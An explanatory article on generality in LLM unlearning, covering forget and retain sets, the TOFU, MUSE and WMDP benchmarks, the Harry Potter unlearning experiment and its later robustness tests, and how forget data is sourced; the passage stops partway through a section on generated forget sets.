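# Generality in LLM Unlearning: Targets, Datasets and Model Access

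## What LLM unlearning is and what generality asks of it

Large language model (LLM) unlearning is the attempt to remove particular data, knowledge or abilities from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Developers face pressure to do this because European law gives people a right to have personal data erased, and because authors and newspapers object to the use of their works. Developers also do not want to distribute a model that can explain how to enhance a virus. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) defines the task as removing the influence of specific "unlearning targets", and the abilities that depend on them, while preserving performance on everything else. A target may be a few training documents, a fact, a novel, a topic or a skill.

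Unlearning is difficult because a language model does not store what it has learned in separate records that an engineer could look up and delete. The model is a very large function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After enough repetitions, some passages become so probable that the model reproduces them word for word, and it can state many facts in answer to a plain question. The weights that help it produce one author's birthplace also help it produce other birthplaces and grammatical sentences.

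Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the process on a small scale in *TOFU*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model, with five passes over questions and answers about invented writers. They measured the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones with ROUGE, a score that runs from 0 to 1. It rose from 0.36 before fine-tuning to 0.98 afterwards. The first score was presumably not closer to 0 because a wrong answer still shares names and stock phrases with the right one.

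The cleanest way to undo such learning would be to remove the unwanted data from the corpus and train a new model on the rest. Researchers treat this model, called the retrained reference, as the standard because it was not influenced by the removed data. An unlearned model should behave like the retrained one, which may still be able to infer some of the removed information. For example, a model retrained without a certain biography may still guess the subject's nationality from the name, and an unlearned model that guesses equally well has lost everything the biography added.

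However, retraining is rarely affordable. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, judge it too expensive to be practical, especially when deletion requests keep arriving. In their example, two people ask for deletion 31 days apart. European data protection law gives the company 30 days for each request, so it cannot wait and handle both in one run. Liu and colleagues point out that retraining also needs the entire original training set, and that finding every passage in it that bears on a target is hard even with enough computing power. Most work therefore concerns approximate methods, which start from the finished model.

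### The common objective

Unlearning usually requires a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should unlearn, and a retain set, which represents what it should keep. Both sets are only samples. Twenty questions about a novelist, for example, cover only part of what one could ask about her. The unlearning scope is the boundary that separates questions whose answers should change from those whose answers should stay the same. This boundary can be very fine, as in Liu and colleagues' example of unlearning economics while retaining econometrics. Yet *Confess What You Know* (2026) observes that most existing work assumes the forget set captures the target in full.

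For methods that change the weights, Liu and colleagues give a common formulation:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_f)\in D_f}\big[\ell(y_f \mid x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell(y \mid x;\theta)\big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, which the procedure can change, $D_f$ for the forget set and $D_r$ for the retain set. Suppose $D_f$ holds a single item from TOFU, whose question $x$ is what genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes in. The fine-tuned model answers "historical fiction", and the desired new response, $y_f$, is "I do not know the answer". $D_r$ also holds one item, a question $x$ about a different author with its correct answer $y$. The loss $\ell$ is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to a response, so it is zero when the response is certain and grows as the response becomes less likely. $\mathbb{E}$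 is the average over a set, which with one item is just that item's loss. The number $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how heavily the retain set counts.

A numerical example shows the effect of $\lambda$. Suppose the model initially gives the new response a probability of 0.01 and the retained answer a probability of 0.9, so the two losses are 4.61 and 0.11. An update to the weights raises the first probability to 0.5 but lowers the second to 0.6, which changes the losses to 0.69 and 0.51. With $\lambda = 1$, the total loss falls from 4.71 to 1.20, so the procedure favours the update despite the damage to the other author. With $\lambda = 20$, the total rises from 6.7 to 10.9, so the procedure will search for a different update. The update reduces the total only if $\lambda$ is below about 9.6. The right value depends on how much collateral loss the operator will tolerate, so it can't be derived mathematically.

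Parts of the formula are optional. Without a retain set, $\lambda$ is zero. Some methods also omit $y_f$. Gradient ascent, one of the simplest, raises the loss on the original answer. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Li, Geng et al., 2025) writes the whole objective this way, with a minus sign in front of the forget loss. The two forms are not equivalent, because a new response gives the model a target to learn, whereas the minus sign only pushes it away from the original answer.

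### The 2024 demand for generality

This objective is general in principle, because $D_f$ can contain any text. Whether unlearning works well for any text, model and operator has to be tested, and in early 2024 there was little evidence. Separate groups had studied toxic replies, private information, the Harry Potter books and gender bias in descriptions of professions, mostly with their own tests. Liu and colleagues describe these studies as dependent on context and task, and note the lack of standard corpora. They close their February 2024 paper with three requirements for future methods, the first of which they label generality, and they kept this statement in their revision of 6 December 2024.

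The generality requirement has three parts. A solution should take into account the "generality of the unlearning target and dataset choice". On a natural reading, a procedure that removes a novelist's biography should also work for a news archive or virology texts, and its success should not depend on a lucky choice of examples. The solution should also "accommodate various model setups including both white-box and black-box scenarios", so that it works both for someone who can change the weights and for someone who can only send prompts and read replies. Finally, it should "consider the specifics of the unlearning method". This part is the vaguest and seems out of place in a requirement about generality, but the research agenda that follows suggests what it may mean. Liu and colleagues want to know how sensitive unlearning methods are to their hyperparameters (settings the operator chooses,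 such as the learning rate), to the computing budget and to the pairing of data and model. A method that needs a new search for settings before it works on a second dataset is general in a weaker sense than one that works unchanged.

The other two requirements are authenticity and precision. Authenticity means that the influence of the data and the associated abilities are both actually removed, so the result holds under many kinds of evaluation, including deliberate attempts to extract the removed material. Precision means that the scope of unlearning has a definite boundary and that the model keeps its general language performance outside it.

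These requirements can conflict. Liu and colleagues' generality clause covers black-box use, where a party without access to the weights can only work on the model's inputs and outputs, yet they doubt that input-based methods produce genuinely unlearned models. A method can therefore satisfy one requirement by means that rule out another, so anyone who calls a method "general" needs to specify in which respect. Generality also remains an open question in recent work. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that privacy rankings vary with the data, the model, the method and the configuration of the attack.

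The word "generality" is also ambiguous in another way. Method generality means that the same procedure works for other targets, datasets, models or levels of access. Generalisation of forgetting means that a single run on a single target also removes the target in wordings and contexts absent from the forget set. Liu and colleagues want both, but ask for them in different parts of their paper. For the second, they write that unlearning must "generalize to similar samples that share common characteristics".

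An unlearning method can work across many targets without its forgetting generalising beyond the forget set, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a company applies the same procedure, with the same settings, to a biography, a newspaper archive and a set of virology papers, and each time the model stops answering the English questions in the forget set. The method is general across these targets, but if the model still answers the same questions in French, the forgetting has not generalised. This is a realistic worry because Liu and colleagues cite evidence that unlearning with English-only examples does not guarantee the same outcome in other languages. The reverse could happen with the procedure Eldan and Russinovich devised in 2023 for the Harry Potter books, which replaces distinctive terms with generic ones ("Quidditch" becomes "Skyball"). A perfected version might remove that fictional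 world under every possible phrasing and still be useless against a target with no vocabulary of its own, such as the ability to reason about computer code. The actual version fell short of this, and later work cited by Maini and colleagues found that information about Harry Potter remained.

### Three benchmarks and their scores

Testing either kind of generality requires shared tasks, and designers of such tasks face a trade-off between realism and control, as *LACUNA* (2026) describes. Early benchmarks used material that pretrained models already contained, which was realistic but gave designers little control over factors such as how much exposure a model had to the information. Later benchmarks introduced synthetic data to gain that control. TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, the three benchmarks that matter most in what follows, balance realism and control differently.

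TOFU (the Task of Fictitious Unlearning) is the most controlled. GPT-4 wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors, 4,000 pairs in all. Maini and colleagues specified attributes such as birthplace, birth year and genre in advance, because a trial batch without such instructions had produced authors born mostly in the 1970s whose titles were full of "echoes" and "whispers". The three splits put 1%, 5% or 10% of the data in the forget set (2, 10 or 20 authors, with 40, 200 or 400 pairs) and the rest in the retain set. Since the authors are fictitious, a model can have learned about them only through fine-tuning, so producing a retrained reference takes little compute. It only requires fine-tuning the same base model on the retain set alone. This is a stand-in for full retraining, because the data of a real person would normally be in the pretraining corpus.

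Forget Quality measures how close an unlearned model comes to that reference. It is computed from the Truth Ratio, which for each question in the forget set is the average probability of several false answers divided by the probability of a paraphrase of the true answer, with every probability adjusted for length. A paraphrase is used because fine-tuning may have inflated the probability of the exact training wording. A model that still retains the fact tends to have a low ratio. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the largest vertical gap between the cumulative distributions of the ratios from the unlearned model and the reference. Forget Quality is the p-value of this test, the probability of a gap at least as large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. When Maini and colleagues compared a model fine-tuned on all the authors with the reference for the 10% split, they obtained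 a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, as expected before any unlearning. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) treats a value above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting.

A high p-value means only that the test did not detect a difference, and the test is less sensitive with fewer questions. By the usual approximation, the gap between the curves has to reach about 0.30 before the p-value falls below 0.05 with 40 questions, but only about 0.10 with 400. The same Forget Quality on the 1% and 10% splits therefore does not indicate the same closeness to the reference. *SOUL* (2024) uses the name differently. It reports one minus the p-value as Forget Quality and associates a high value with greater divergence between the forget and retain sets, so its figures cannot be compared with the others without conversion, and may not be comparable even then.

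Model Utility summarises what the unlearned model has kept. It uses three sets of questions, increasingly distant from the target: the retain set, questions about real authors, and general facts about the world. On each set, Maini and colleagues measure the probability of the correct answer, the ROUGE overlap, and a version of the Truth Ratio rescaled so that higher is better. Model Utility is the harmonic mean of the resulting nine numbers, so low values affect it strongly. If eight of the nine were 0.9 and one were 0.1, the ordinary mean would be 0.81 and the harmonic mean 0.48. Forget Quality and Model Utility need to be read together, because a model that outputs gibberish may score well on Forget Quality and an untouched model scores well on Model Utility. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026), which still relies on TOFU, selects its settings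 by the harmonic mean of both scores.

MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) uses real text. Its news part consists of BBC articles from after August 2023, randomly divided into forget, retain and holdout sets. In its books part, the Harry Potter novels are the forget set and pages from a fan wiki are the retain set, so a method has to remove the novels but keep common knowledge about them. MUSE has six criteria. Three concern the data's owner: the model should not continue passages verbatim, should not answer questions about their content, and should not show detectable signs that the text was in its training data. MUSE checks for such signs with a membership inference test, which tries to tell training text from unused text by how probable each is under the model, and compares the test's success with that on a retrained model. The other three criteria concern whoever runs the model.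 The model should still perform well on the retain set, and the method should handle large forget sets and repeated requests. Like TOFU, MUSE has a retrained model as a reference, but its forget sets are far larger, with 0.8 million tokens in the news part against 0.15 million in TOFU.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests unlearning of a body of hazardous knowledge, and has no retrained model as a reference. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) assembled 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. To avoid publishing instructions for causing harm, they chose questions that border on dangerous information or form a component of it. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%, and unlearning aims to lower accuracy to that level while maintaining scores on general tests. A retrained model would probably score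 above 25%, because it could rule out some wrong options using ordinary biology, so chance is an imperfect substitute for one. The questions are not the forget set, which for biosecurity consists of research papers, so a fall in accuracy already involves some generalisation from one form of text to another. In results from March 2024, their own method lowered the accuracy of the open model Zephyr-7B from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biosecurity questions, and from 58.5% to 57.0% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Within MMLU, though, the scores for virology and computer security dropped steeply.

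## What is to be forgotten: data, facts, works and abilities

TOFU compares an unlearned model with a retrained reference model, whereas WMDP tests only whether the model can still answer its questions, regardless of where it learned the answers. Liu and colleagues relate this difference to the purpose of unlearning. They argue that removing the influence of data is often crucial for protecting intellectual property, while removing capabilities is more useful for safety.

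*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) divides possible targets by how they relate to the training data. Observed information is what the training data literally contain, such as the sentence "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567". Latent information appears in no document, but the model can derive it from patterns in the documents. Higher-order concepts are complex combinations of the two, such as "Spiderman", Cubism and mathematical reasoning. The paper acknowledges that the border between latent information and higher-order concepts is somewhat arbitrary. The border around observed information matters more in practice, because a developer can search a training set and delete documents from it, but cannot do the same with the weights of a trained model. For example, a novel's text is observed information, but its fictional world is a concept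 that the model may have picked up from many places.

### Two tests of success

If the target is data, the standard is the retrained reference. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, write the task as

$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*)$$

Here $p^*$ is the distribution of replies from the retrained reference, $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of distributions a given method can reach, and $D$ is a measure of distance. The best unlearned model, $p_u$, is the one closest to the reference. This definition does not forbid any particular reply. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a retrained model can still produce a deleted phone number because it has learned what such numbers look like. The unlearned model is then allowed to produce it equally often. The reference is also not unique, because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples.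 Two models trained on the same data can therefore reply differently to the same prompt, and a sensible $D$ has to tolerate differences of that size.

If the target is knowledge or an ability, unlearning succeeds only if nobody can elicit it from the model, wherever the model learned it. Evaluators cannot compare the result with a model retrained without the relevant documents unless someone can find every document that contributed. They have to search for prompts that elicit the target, and failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

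A model cannot always meet both standards. If a retrained model would answer 60% of WMDP's questions correctly, an unlearned model must also score 60% to match it, but must score near chance for the knowledge to count as unavailable.

Suppression in the strict sense keeps the target out of a model's replies without changing its weights, for example by filtering the output. Ren and colleagues and Bogen and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include methods such as fine-tuning a model to answer "I don't know". Ren and colleagues classify methods by whether their designers intend to remove knowledge from the model or only to restrict its behaviour. They suggest that data protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal, while controlling the output may be enough for harmful knowledge. The classification helps in choosing a method, but the designers' intention is a poor guide to what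 a method actually does. Ren and colleagues discuss findings that many methods intended for removal may in practice behave like suppression.

Bogen and colleagues argue that neither aim can replace the other. Filtering output leaves the data's influence in the weights, and deleting data doesn't guarantee that the model will stop producing similar output. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training set contains no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but the model can still draw him because the set includes photographs that people took and shared from places such as Disney World.

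### Three targets with unclear edges

Suppose a publisher asks a developer to make a model forget a novel. If the developer deletes the text and retrains, the new model will still learn the plot and characters from reviews and fan sites, some of which quote the book. Whether this counts as failure depends on the publisher's complaint. Bogen and colleagues point out that US copyright protects the expression in a work and not its ideas or facts, so a model that can summarise the plot but not reproduce the prose may be all the publisher can ask for. MUSE adopts roughly this standard for the Harry Potter novels.

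If the model must forget the fictional world itself, the developer has to decide how much related material to delete. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman as an example. Deleting every copyrighted image would leave photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Deleting everything related to comic books, spiders, and the colours red and blue would remove far more than anyone intended. A filter has to recognise Spiderman to block him, so the information remains somewhere in the system. The filter would probably also block legal parodies.

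A model can also infer a private fact from two public ones. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, one document says that Carlos is going to Susan's house for a party on Thursday, and another says that Susan lives in Philadelphia. A model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, though he might attend by video call. No document states this conclusion, so there is none to delete, and a model retrained on the same corpus would infer it again. To make the conclusion unavailable, the developer would have to remove one of the premises or weaken the model's ability to combine them. Training the model to refuse this one question would achieve little, because a user could ask for the premises separately. Liu and colleagues see this as a general obstacle, because defining the scope of unlearning requires determining which facts logically imply others.

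The law does not always settle which standard applies. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a person objects only that a company used her data without consent, so inferences about her from properly obtained data may be acceptable. California's privacy regulators, however, treat inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone.

Biology that serves both medicine and weapons is even harder to unlearn. A developer can delete the few documents that are dangerous in themselves, such as one giving the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. But most of the relevant ability comes from texts that are individually harmless and useful, and physicians and vaccine researchers need what they contain. Bogen and colleagues make the same point about school chemistry, from which one can derive the formulas of toxic molecules. There is therefore no natural forget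 set whose removal would define a reference model.

Unavailability is also difficult to define here, because the danger depends on the user. Someone who already has most of the necessary knowledge may need only one innocuous detail or a clearer explanation. Users can also put missing information into the prompt and have the model reason with it. Bogen and colleagues object that WMDP's multiple-choice format does not allow such open-ended reasoning. A low score therefore shows that the model fails at one kind of question, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem about what a determined user could do with the model.

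### The Harry Potter experiment

The best-known early attempt to unlearn a work shows how easily the standards become mixed. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model from Meta, forget J. K. Rowling's books. Pretraining the model had taken over 184,000 GPU-hours, while the final fine-tuning for unlearning took an hour or two of GPU time.

Their stated goal was to imitate a model retrained without a subset of its training data, and they called it an "unwanted side-effect" if the model also forgot the Wikipedia article about the books. But they had no access to Llama-2's training data, and their forget set combined 2.1 million tokens from the books with a million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and wiki-style entries. They also tested for any familiarity with the Harry Potter universe. Liu and colleagues accordingly describe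 the target as Harry Potter content "irrespective of where the content was learned".

Eldan and Russinovich first considered gradient ascent, but explained why it works badly for unlearning the Harry Potter books. In the sentence "Harry Potter went up to him and said, 'Hello. My name is", the next word is "Harry". Penalising that prediction would mostly damage the model's understanding of the phrase "my name is". After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", penalising "Ron" would eventually make "Hermione" the most likely word, which is also knowledge from the books. They therefore needed a plausible alternative for each token, the one that a model unfamiliar with the books would have predicted.

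To estimate it, they began with the names. They had GPT-4 go through passages of the books, list distinctive expressions and propose generic substitutes, which produced a dictionary of about 1,500 entries. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy" and "Ron" became "Tom". They substituted these terms in the text, ran the original model on the result and recorded its score for every possible next token. They also made a second model, the reinforced model, by training Llama-2 further on the forget set. Tokens whose scores were higher in this model were probably specific to the books. The two sets of scores were combined as follows:

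$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{translated}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{translated}})$$

$v_{\text{translated}}$ holds the original model's scores on the translated text, which uses generic names, and $v_{\text{reinforced}}$ holds the reinforced model's scores on the original text. ReLU keeps positive differences and turns negative ones into zero. The correction strength $\alpha$ was 5. If "Ron" scores 4 in the original model and 9 in the reinforced model, while "her" scores 3 in both, "Ron" drops to 4 − 5 × (9 − 4) = −21, and "her" stays at 3 and becomes the new label.

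Finally, Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned the original model to predict these labels from the unaltered text. After "They directed their", for example, the label was "gaze" instead of "wands". The names stayed in the input because the aim was to break the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic". If the procedure had only renamed the hero, a user could have translated the names back. Without correction, the procedure would also have taught the model sentences such as "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Jon'". To reduce such inconsistencies, they ignored repeated appearances of a term within a block of text and lowered the scores of substitutes for terms that had already occurred.

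The main test used 300 prompts, each based on a passage from the books, and classified the model's continuations. A continuation with names or details unique to the books counted five times as much as one that introduced wizards or similar themes without a cue in the prompt. The resulting familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007 after 120 training steps. For the prompt "Harry Potter studies", the probability of "magic" fell from 0.22 to zero. Scores on seven general benchmarks changed little, with the largest drop on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 0.440 to 0.414. Unlearning with the substitute names but not the reinforced model could reach the same familiarity score only with larger losses on these benchmarks. Unlearning with the reinforced model but not the names failed even on basic prompts about Harry's friends.

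The model retained some knowledge and still named Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools. Eldan and Russinovich regarded such leaks as Wikipedia-level knowledge that would not require reading the books. They acknowledged that their prompts might miss more adversarial ways of extracting information and released the model so that others could try them.

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) found further signs that the unlearned model retained content from the Harry Potter books. The study split the first four books into about 1,000 chunks and compared how the original and unlearned models scored each one, using a measure based on the least probable words. It flagged 188 chunks where unlearning might have failed, and some prompts from them led to continuations very similar to the original story. The unlearned model also correctly answered questions about the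 books, such as what kind of animal Hedwig is.

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, tested the model more systematically. Its familiarity score was 77% below the original model's and remained lower when they translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian, so the forgetting had generalised to some extent. But the score rose when they put the opening lines of the first book in the prompt, and it nearly matched the original Llama-2's after they fine-tuned the model on 8,000 sentences from the books, about 10% of the text. On short-answer trivia, the unlearned model did slightly better than the original. Lynch and colleagues suspect that the familiarity score favours the method, because a high score requires the model to write the distinctive terms that the unlearning taught it to avoid. They also trained simple classifiers on the model's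 internal activations, and for easy questions these recovered the correct answer as accurately as they did from the original model.

*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) gives examples in which asking a question in Russian was enough to obtain basic facts about the characters. This is compatible with the lower average that Lynch and colleagues measured in Russian, since a model can lose much of its fluency about a subject and still answer the simplest questions. More recent methods have not solved the problem. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) describes automated adversarial prompts that still extract details of the books from supposedly unlearned models.

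The model also lost knowledge it should have kept. Lynch and colleagues measured losses in related subjects, including English mythology and the production of the films. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) shows outputs denying that Rowling wrote the series and, for another prompt, that any such series exists. A model retrained without the novels would have learned both facts from newspapers. The unlearned model thus falls short of both standards, because it gets facts wrong that the retrained model would know and still reveals information that should be unavailable.

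### How often the model met the knowledge

Harry Potter is an extreme target because the books are so widely discussed. Eldan and Russinovich wrote that even a slight hint in a prompt might lead a model to produce a series of related completions. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) directly tested whether frequent exposure makes knowledge harder to remove.

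In their controlled experiment, they generated 10,000 fictitious biographies and 60,000 questions about them, and trained four small GPT-2-type models, with 20 to 210 million weights, from scratch. Biographies of one sixth of the people, the high-count group, appeared in training ten times as often, in varying wordings, as those of a low-count group of the same size. By the end of training, the models answered about 80% of unseen questions correctly for both groups, so unequal starting knowledge was unlikely to explain any later difference.

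Krishnan and colleagues then unlearned one attribute at a time, such as a person's employer, using only questions and answers. They tested the result with questions and by having the model complete a sentence from the biography. With gradient ascent on the smallest model, accuracy on the questions fell below 20% for both groups, but completion accuracy dropped 20% more for the low-count group. The frequently repeated employers had mostly disappeared from the answers but remained more accessible in running text. Larger models showed a wider gap between the two tests. The pattern also held for SimNPO, a less aggressive method related to gradient ascent, but not for training the model to reply "I don't know", where completion accuracy never fell below 98% for either group, presumably because the model had only memorised a new phrase.

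The second experiment used OLMo-7B, whose training corpus is public, so Krishnan and colleagues could count how often the two parts of a fact appear close together. China and Beijing appear together about 28 million times, and Aruba and Oranjestad about 44,000 times. The researchers counted these pairs for three sets of facts and had the model unlearn either the rare facts or the common ones.

| Facts | Median count, rare group | Median count, common group | Ratio |
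|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| Mixed facts from Wikipedia | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |

For the same loss of general performance, the model forgot common facts less than rare ones. Its answers about common facts sometimes deteriorated, but even then, when Krishnan and colleagues showed it a question with the correct answer and measured the probabilities of "true" and "false", performance did not fall below 99%.

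These results show that difficulty varies greatly within one kind of target, but each experiment compares only two levels of exposure, so they do not show how difficulty grows with each additional exposure. The effect of frequency is also hard to isolate, because a fact that appears more often usually appears in more wordings and alongside more related facts, and either could make it harder to remove. The controlled experiment rules out some of these explanations, but not the variety of wording. The finding is mildly encouraging for privacy, since most people who ask for deletion are not famous. It also means that a method's success on obscure individuals is little evidence that it would work on a famous novel.

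### Whether a method should depend on the kind of target

Liu and colleagues demand that unlearning methods suit many targets, but they do not fully argue for this. One could argue that a method should not depend on one kind of target because requests vary, developers do not know them in advance, and success on one kind may depend on features peculiar to it.

The range of targets in the early studies strongly supports the premise that unlearning requests vary. One request can combine several kinds of target. For example, a person may want her posts deleted and also want the model not to reveal her address.

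Developers' ignorance of future requests matters most for methods that need preparation. Some procedures organise training so that deleting a document later requires only partial retraining. Bogen and colleagues note that one cannot add such a procedure to an existing model such as Llama 3 405B. A developer who had prepared to delete individual documents would also have no remedy for a request about a topic spread across thousands of them. This ignorance matters less for methods that start from a finished model, because developers will usually know what kind of request they have received when it arrives and could then choose among several specialised methods.

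The worry about peculiarities has the best evidence. Eldan and Russinovich suspected that the books' many distinctive names had helped, and doubted that the procedure would work as well on non-fiction, which has fewer such names and often conveys abstract ideas. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) extends the approach to real people, but they also have names to replace. To unlearn facts about the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, for instance, the method replaces his name with that of a lesser-known or generic person and uses the model's predictions for the altered text. Krishnan and colleagues identify another peculiarity, a fact's frequency, whose effect would be hidden in a benchmark of equally rare facts.

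Together, the premises make a strong case for testing a method on several kinds of target before calling it general. They do not establish the stronger claim that a single method should handle all of them. A serious objection to that claim is that targets with different success tests may need different methods. Bogen and colleagues argue that researchers have to evaluate each technique against a specific legal or policy regime, because general claims about the wider impact of unlearning are likely to be wrong. They also reject the hope of a model that can do "everything but X", because the capacity to generalise that makes these models useful also lets them reconstruct much of the removed material.

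An unlearning procedure could arguably still be general if it took the success test as an input. In the common objective, the operator chooses the desired response, $y_f$. For hazardous knowledge, this can be a refusal. For deleted data, it can be an estimate of the retrained reference model's output, which Eldan and Russinovich tried to compute. The same optimisation would then work for both, although the operator would still have to specify which outcome they want.

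This answers the objection only in part. The reference's replies are unknown for most real requests, so the operator would be training towards a guess. And if a law requires that particular documents no longer influence the weights, good replies are not enough to show compliance, however well the operator chose them. Retraining, or a procedure with an equivalent guarantee, may be the only adequate response, but it would not stop a model from inferring Carlos's whereabouts. It is therefore reasonable to expect one method to work for a novel, a person and a scientific topic when all three must become unavailable, but much less reasonable to expect it to certify the deletion of documents, which is a different task.

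## How the forget set and retain set represent the target

A forget set is only a sample of its target, so a method can fit the sample while affecting less or more than the target. After unlearning with twenty questions about a novelist, a model might have lost its knowledge of her, but it might also have learned to refuse only questions worded like those twenty, or to refuse questions about any novelist. Testing on the forget set alone cannot distinguish these outcomes, because the model refuses all twenty questions in each case.

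Evaluators therefore need questions about the target that the method has not used. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) separates the target set, the 20 question-answer pairs from which a model learned about a TOFU author, from the forget set, 20 newly constructed pairs about the same author. A sample of questions can miss much of the target. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) applied RMU, the method introduced with WMDP, to 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster. They then recovered 4% of the facts from a small Llama model with direct questions, but 80% once they added questions that did not name the disaster.

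### Four sources of forget data

The most direct source is the training corpus. TOFU uses it, and it is the obvious choice for a request to delete known documents, because those documents are the target. But the operator must have the corpus and know which records matter. Outsiders working on an open model often lack the corpus, as Eldan and Russinovich did with Llama-2. Developers have it but may not know where to look. Jha and Allouah (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, point out that someone who wants a model to stop reproducing a song cannot know which documents, quotations and near-duplicates among trillions of tokens support that behaviour.

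Their benchmark, CleanSlate, starts from such a request and tests different ways of turning it into a forget set. Forget sets built by matching keywords or exact strings often led to weak suppression. As a stress test, Jha and Allouah also built forget sets directly from the reference passages used in the evaluation. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* reports that this suppressed the requested passages almost completely, but the models also got worse on content that nobody had asked to remove. Better forget data improved suppression but did not specify the limits of what to remove.

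An operator without the corpus can prompt the model and use its answers as forget data. These answers reflect what the model has learned, including its errors. However, the approach fails if the model refuses to answer, or if some of the relevant knowledge appears only in response to prompts the operator has not thought of. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), which recovers forget data about an entity without the original corpus, normally requires the data to cover about 90% or more of the target. Relaxing this requirement weakened forgetting.

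A third possibility is to have a language model write the forget set from a description of the target. This needs almost no human work, but the model has to be able to write accurately about the subject. It can do so at length for virology or Harry Potter, but probably not at all for a private person who appears on a single web page. It may invent facts about that person that are absent from the model undergoing unlearning.

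Finally, the operator can collect outside documents on the topic, such as the research papers in WMDP's biosecurity set or Wikipedia pages about a public figure. This approach assumes that the documents cover roughly what the model learned from other texts, and it cannot be used when no such documents exist. Selecting them can also be expensive. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2025) states that an expert-made set for hazardous knowledge may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

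### Damaged and generated forget sets

*LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests how good a forget set has to be by deliberately degrading good ones in three ways. The first masks 30% of the tokens in each document, as if the operator had only fragments. The second replaces the documents with paraphrases written by the model that is about to undergo unlearning. The third uses paraphrases that carry a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in word choice that companies use to recognise text from their models. An operator who generates forget data with a commercial model may get a watermark without wanting it.

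The first experiment used RMU, which pushes the model's internal activations on forget text towards a random vector. With clean documents, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions fell from 63.9% to 32.3%. With the damaged versions, it fell to between 31.3% and 33.8%, and MMLU accuracy was nearly the same in all cases. Masking noticeably weakened forgetting only when it covered more than 30% of the text. A watermark strong enough to make the text clumsy and repetitive also weakened forgetting somewhat, leaving accuracy at 37.6%.

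Wang and colleagues attribute this to key terms surviving. Paraphrasing preserved about 95% of the words that a language model had marked as most relevant to biosecurity, and RMU worked about as well on these words alone as on full documents. Models unlearned with damaged data also failed on mostly the same questions as the model unlearned with clean data, with an overlap of over 93%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models lost the same knowledge. But two broken models that both tend to choose option A, whatever the question, would also make the same mistakes. This may have happened here, since sample outputs from these models on biosecurity text consist of punctuation and stray symbols.

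The second experiment used MUSE's Harry Potter task and NPO (negative preference optimization), which lowers the probability of the forget text relative to the original model. The score for verbatim continuation fell from 99.8 to nearly zero with every version of the data. The results for traces of training were much weaker. MUSE's score for them, which should be zero, moved from −57.5 to −42.1 with clean text and only to −53.4 with paraphrases. These results do not support Wang and colleagues' claim of strong suppression of privacy leakage. Membership tests examine a passage's wording, which a paraphrase changes while preserving the content. Paraphrased data therefore look adequate for removing knowledge, but much less so for deleting the influence of particular records.

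All of these damaged sets came from the right documents, but Zhu and colleagues studied an operator who has only the name of a topic. They had GPT-4o-mini list 10 subfields and then write 20 bullet points per subfield for each of four audiences, from elementary school pupils to PhD students. The model then wrote five textbook chapters for each of the 800 bullet points. The forget set consists of the 20,000 longest sentences from these 4,000 chapters.

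Zhu and colleagues compared this textbook with three alternatives: a set selected by experts, text that GPT-4o-mini selected from two large web corpora, and a simple list of facts generated from a keyword. For Harry Potter, excerpts from the novels replaced the expert set. They tested three unlearning methods on Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. They scored each run by averaging the percentage fall in accuracy on the target with the percentage change in general ability. For example, with the expert biosecurity set, RMU reduced Mistral's accuracy on the target by 54.2% and its general ability by 5.2%, for a score of (54.2 − 5.2) / 2 = 24.5. The table gives their scores averaged over the six combinations of model and method.

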